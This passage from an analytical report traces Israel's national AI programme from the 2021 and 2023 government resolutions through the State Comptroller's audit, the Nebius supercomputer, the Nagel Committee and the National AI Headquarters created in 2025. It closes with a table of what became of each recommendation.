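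The resolution did not create a central administration. It also protects the independence of the Planning and Budgeting Committee, so ministers could only ask that committee to consider taking part. The plan for university staff and students therefore depended on the voluntary cooperation of a body outside the government's control.

Netanyahu returned to power at the end of 2022, and in February 2023 his government passed Resolution 173, which added as much as NIS 500 million for a second phase from 2023 to 2026. TELEM's members did not sign the agreement to carry out this phase until September 2024, and they moved its dates to 2024–2027. The Initiative's budget was to be NIS 10 billion, half of it new money. The two phases together were equal to about a tenth of the total and at most a fifth of the new money.

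Between these two resolutions, at Israel's AI Week in 2022, Ben-Israel argued that Israel was more agile without a national strategy. He said Israel had no national defence strategy either, and "We did very well without a strategy." He compared this with the Jewish tradition of living by an oral interpretation of the Torah alongside the written text. He accepted that the result was more chaotic than in other countries. Berry was more guarded, saying the situation "can be awful" but that Israel could make use of it.

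Ben-Israel's argument contradicts the 2020 report and rests on a weak comparison with defence. The Israeli army may lack a written strategy, but it has one chain of command and a large permanent budget, and the AI programme had neither.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The State Comptroller of Israel examined the programme between June 2023 and March 2024 at the innovation, defence and finance ministries, the Innovation Authority, the Planning and Budgeting Committee and the NSC. The auditors compared the budget for the first phase with the value of the agreements that the agencies had signed by the end of 2023. This measure was generous because it counted a signed agreement in full even if nobody had yet done the work.

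| Component | Approved (NIS million) | Committed by end of 2023 (NIS million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Human capital | 62 | 34 | 55% |
| Whole first phase | 550 | 220 | 40% |

Even the 40% depended on a last-minute agreement. On 31 December 2023, the final day of the phase, the defence ministry's research directorate signed a NIS 37 million deal with an international company for a Hebrew and Arabic language model. Without that deal, the share would have been 33%. The directorate had also failed to set up the computing infrastructure it had promised for training large models. The war that began in October 2023 may have caused some of the delay, but less than three months of the phase remained when it started.

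The Planning and Budgeting Committee awarded about 50 scholarships, while the Telem Committee had recommended roughly 1,000. The partners had set aside about NIS 24 million for hiring faculty and NIS 20 million for research grants, but the Planning and Budgeting Committee carried out neither measure. Neither it nor the Innovation Authority had up-to-date figures on how many AI researchers Israel had. Data literacy received no funding in either phase, and the education ministry was not a party to the agreements.

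The Comptroller's main explanation was that no government body had overall responsibility for the programme. The innovation ministry had launched a broader national programme in July 2022 but stopped pursuing it after the change of government. The Comptroller agreed with Ben-Israel and Matania about the problem but recommended a different solution, in which the innovation ministry would lead the work and the prime minister would supervise it through the NSC.

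The lack of a central body cannot be the whole explanation, because under the same loose arrangement the agencies committed 76% of the money for language work but only 11% of the money for computing. This is probably because a supercomputer needs one large tender, so a single delay holds up most of the budget, while language work can proceed through many smaller contracts.

The people running the programme gave a much more positive account. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reported "impressive achievements in all its defined areas of activity" and described a central directorate and a scientific advisory committee under Yoav Shoham, a leading AI researcher. But it also acknowledged shortages of faculty, industry experts, computing power and accessible data, and said that the number of AI faculty was stagnating. Both committees had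 identified most of these shortages in 2020.

### The national supercomputer

The computing project eventually produced a supercomputer. The Innovation Authority chose Nebius to build it, a cloud company founded by Arkady Volozh, who used to run the Russian internet company Yandex. JNS's *Nebius to build Jewish state's National AI Supercomputer* put the investment at more than NIS 500 million, of which the state would pay NIS 160 million. The state also planned to spend about NIS 90 million on "moonshots", large research projects that would use the supercomputer and public data, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer*.

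From 18 January 2026, researchers and companies could apply for access to the national supercomputer. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026) offered 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors over the coming years, at less than the market price. Globes estimated the whole machine's capacity at 4,000 processors.

The delay's one benefit was that chips had improved enormously. A B200 can sustain roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second when training a neural network. At that rate, 1,000 of them could train GPT-3 in about three and a half days, a job that would have taken the 88,000 ordinary cores in the Initiative's plan more than two years. But by then GPT-3 was more than five years old, and researchers needed more computing power. Globes judged the machine inadequate for both industry and universities.

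### The Nagel Committee and its critics

Netanyahu had meanwhile ordered another plan from the Nagel Committee, which began work in April 2025 and submitted its report on 4 August. Its members were mostly former army and intelligence officers, with two computer science professors, according to Globes. The Innovation Authority, the innovation ministry and the Planning and Budgeting Committee were only consulted. Ben-Israel and Matania had included these agencies' leaders and still offended them. Limiting the agencies to consultation made the plan quicker to write but gave them little reason to support it.

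The committee wanted NIS 25 billion over five years and a new body in the Prime Minister's Office. About NIS 18 billion was for computing, mainly a state-owned supercomputer with some 60,000 processors by the end of 2029. The supercomputer would serve at least 50 research groups and 100 companies. Ryan Gity, the committee's secretary, wrote in The Jerusalem Post that a senior Israeli academic had access to one or two processors but could get thousands by moving to a technology company. He counted about 120 researchers in core AI fields across all of Israel's universities, compared with about 70 at the University of California, Berkeley.

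The committee also revived the Initiative's goal of ranking among the world's top five, this time measured by Tortoise's index. In November 2025, INSS argued that both the ranking and the supercomputer were status symbols. Its analysts showed that a country could easily rise in an index without helping its citizens. In 2024, Israel rose in indices from Oxford Insights, a consultancy, and Stanford University. The analysts concluded that Israel rose only because both organizations had mistaken a paper on regulatory principles for an official national AI policy, although the government had never adopted it. Oxford Insights' error alone took Israel past the Nagel Committee's target for the Oxford index before the committee had finished its report.

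INSS made a weaker case against the supercomputer. It argued that most of the committee's vision required running existing models, which takes much less computing than training new ones, and that private companies had developed nearly all the largest models. It preferred a computing centre run by the universities, vouchers for buying cloud services, and a modest government facility for sensitive data. It also proposed that foreign technology companies build further data centres in Israel with local partners. But INSS had earlier recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors. Its real disagreement with Nagel was about who should own and manage the equipment, and its argument on this is persuasive. The government took more than four years to open a much smaller machine, so it would probably struggle to keep 60,000 processors up to date.

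### Israel's place in the rankings

The State Comptroller of Israel found that the country fell from fifth to ninth in Tortoise's index between 2019 and 2024, but the starting year appears to be wrong. The Initiative's report and the Telem report both put Israel 12th in 2019, and the Telem report puts it fifth in 2020. The Comptroller also gives the fifth place as out of 62 countries, whereas the December 2019 edition covered 54.

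Ynetnews' *New report on AI in Israel highlights strengths, challenges* lists Israel as fifth in 2021 and 2022 and seventh in 2023. The latest figure is ninth, from the 2024 edition, which the Nagel Committee and INSS were still relying on in 2025. Israel rose seven places to fifth, then fell four to ninth. The rise came before the government had adopted any AI plan, so it is difficult to blame the later fall mainly on the lack of one.

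The sub-rankings also weigh against the theory that government neglect caused the decline. Between 2019 and 2024, Israel rose from 46th to 32nd for government strategy and from 36th to 26th for infrastructure, even though the index had added 29 countries. Only its operating environment got worse, falling from 50th to 65th. INSS offers another explanation for the overall fall: Tortoise gives heavy weight to absolute numbers, such as how many AI models a country produces, which puts small countries at a disadvantage.

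### The National AI Headquarters

On 21 September 2025 the government adopted the main points of Nagel's report in Resolution 3375 and created the National AI Headquarters, which many English sources call the National AI Directorate. Its head reports directly to the prime minister. Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general who once commanded the military intelligence unit for satellite and mapping data, became its head on 12 October. The Prime Minister's Office now had the kind of central body that Ben-Israel and Matania had wanted, five years after the Initiative's report.

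It was a modest start. Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025) gave a budget of NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective* (2025) compared the resolution with Nagel's recommendations and found several gaps:

- Nagel wanted 25 to 30 core staff on salaries of NIS 70,000 to 95,000 a month. The government allowed 20 posts and left the new head to negotiate their pay.
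- The money came partly from across-the-board cuts in other ministries, although the committee had warned against building the new body out of other agencies' posts and budgets.
- Nagel wanted a law that defined the body's powers. The resolution only told its head to examine whether one was necessary.
- The resolution set no sum for the national plan, which the Headquarters was to write within 120 days.

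That deadline passed in January 2026. In May, ministers approved a preliminary work plan, described in JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*. The plan would give universities and the public sector access to 5,000 advanced processors a year from 2027 to 2032. The government would also try to attract Israeli scientists home and set up centres to develop practical uses of AI.

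The full national plan followed on 16 June. Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) lists its main provisions, including a target of 100,000 processors in Israel, a national quantum computer and a National AI Institute. The plan also calls for AI training for workers and students, and for the government to prepare a long-term policy on changes in the labour market. It gives priority to AI for cybersecurity and for machines that act in the physical world. These priorities are closer to the Initiative than to the narrower Telem plan.

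The funding is much less clear than the goals. Globes reported in August that the plan had no itemised budget, though it put the Headquarters' own budget for 2026 at NIS 3 billion. The Headquarters had expected NIS 2.5 billion for processors on top of NIS 1.1 billion already approved for the Planning and Budgeting Committee. The finance ministry combined the two sums, which left an increase of only NIS 1 billion. At Nvidia's price of $135,000 each, 100,000 of its newest processors would cost $13.5 billion. Officials were reportedly ready to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 more processors for government and universities, about one year's supply under the May plan, and to encourage private companies to buy tens of thousands.

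This would bring the government close to the approach INSS had recommended, in which the state counts all the computing power in the country but owns little of it. It would also make the target easier to reach on paper, since companies might have bought many of the processors anyway. Electricity was another obstacle. The regulator had stopped approving grid connections for data centres for four months, which froze dozens of projects. Nagel had called for a national energy plan to prevent such a crisis, but in Resolution 3375 the government only asked the Headquarters to study AI's effects on the energy sector.

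The government was also planning to put its new supercomputer abroad, because it could build one there faster. This conflicts with the Initiative's reasons for wanting a machine inside Israel and with Askal's own warning about foreign control. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reported him saying that within five to seven years, countries without a plan for controlling AI in their infrastructure would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies.

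The new body has not ended the rivalry between agencies. In April 2026, two months before ministers approved the national plan, the Israel Innovation Authority published its own draft AI strategy for the high-tech industry, *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI*. The finance ministry's budget department, whose deputy director had signed the letter of protest in 2019, raised similar objections in 2026. It doubted the plan and complained, according to Globes, that the Headquarters and TELEM had overlapping responsibility for buying chips.

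The election due in autumn 2026 put this in some doubt. Netanyahu's party, Likud, had announced that one of its candidates, the entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky, would be responsible for AI in the next government. On 9 November, however, Askal was still in charge and promoting the same goals. At AI Week he spoke of 100,000 processors, a quantum computer and a national AI model, according to Arutz Sheva's *ישראל נערכת לעידן חדש* (2026), or "Israel prepares for a new era". The National AI Institute opened the same day. It will work on nine national challenges, including health, education and the ageing population, and aims to complete five missions within a year, according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). The Headquarters had therefore survived at least until then, but it rests on a government resolution, not a law, so a new government could close it with another resolution.

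### What became of each recommendation

The table compares the Initiative's main recommendations with what the government and its agencies had done by December 2026. The last column shows how each measure came about.

| Recommendation | What happened | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Administration in the Prime Minister's Office | The government created the National AI Headquarters in September 2025 | Nagel Committee |
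| NIS 10 billion over five years | Governments approved about NIS 1 billion in 2021 and 2023; the Headquarters had NIS 3 billion for 2026 | Telem Committee, then the Headquarters |
| HPC | Nebius built a supercomputer, which opened to applicants in January 2026 | The Initiative's computing team, through the Telem Committee |
| Local cloud | Project Nimbus is moving most government computing to the cloud | Separate government project |
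| Four to six research centres | TELEM set up a national AI laboratory by 2025; the National AI Institute opened in November 2026 | Telem Committee, then the Headquarters |
| Faculty employment | The hiring fund was still unused at the end of 2023; a 2026 scheme aims to bring back 100 scientists | Telem Committee, then the Headquarters |
| Data literacy | Neither Telem phase covered it; the 2026 plan has 30 hours of AI lessons a year in grades 8 and 9 | The Headquarters |
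| Data access | The Innovation Authority is funding shared data repositories | Innovation Authority |
| Regulation | Two ministries published principles in December 2023; a platform for regulatory sandboxes followed in July 2025 | Innovation and justice ministries |

Only the supercomputer can be clearly traced to the Initiative, through Berry's work on both plans. The evidence that the Initiative led to the Headquarters is circumstantial. Nagel and Dagan had both taken part in the Initiative, but by 2025 the Comptroller had made the lack of a central body a public issue, so the Nagel Committee could have reached the same conclusion without the earlier report.

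Several of the measures are also narrower than what the Initiative proposed. Project Nimbus serves government offices, whereas the Initiative's local cloud was meant for researchers and companies as well. The 2026 scheme for scientists had attracted three people by August, and it does not change the rules on royalties or joint posts, as Ben-Israel and Matania wanted. Thirty hours of lessons for two year groups is much less than the Initiative's proposal to teach data literacy from primary school onwards.

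Data access comes closer to the original idea, at least in agriculture. One of the repositories that the Israel Innovation Authority funds will collect data from fields near the Gaza border and offer it to developers, along with trained models, to help farmers improve their crops. The company behind it belongs to kibbutzim that farm about 500,000 dunams (50,000 hectares). The repository resembles the agriculture project that the three officials, one of whom was the Innovation Authority's chairman, singled out for criticism in 2019.
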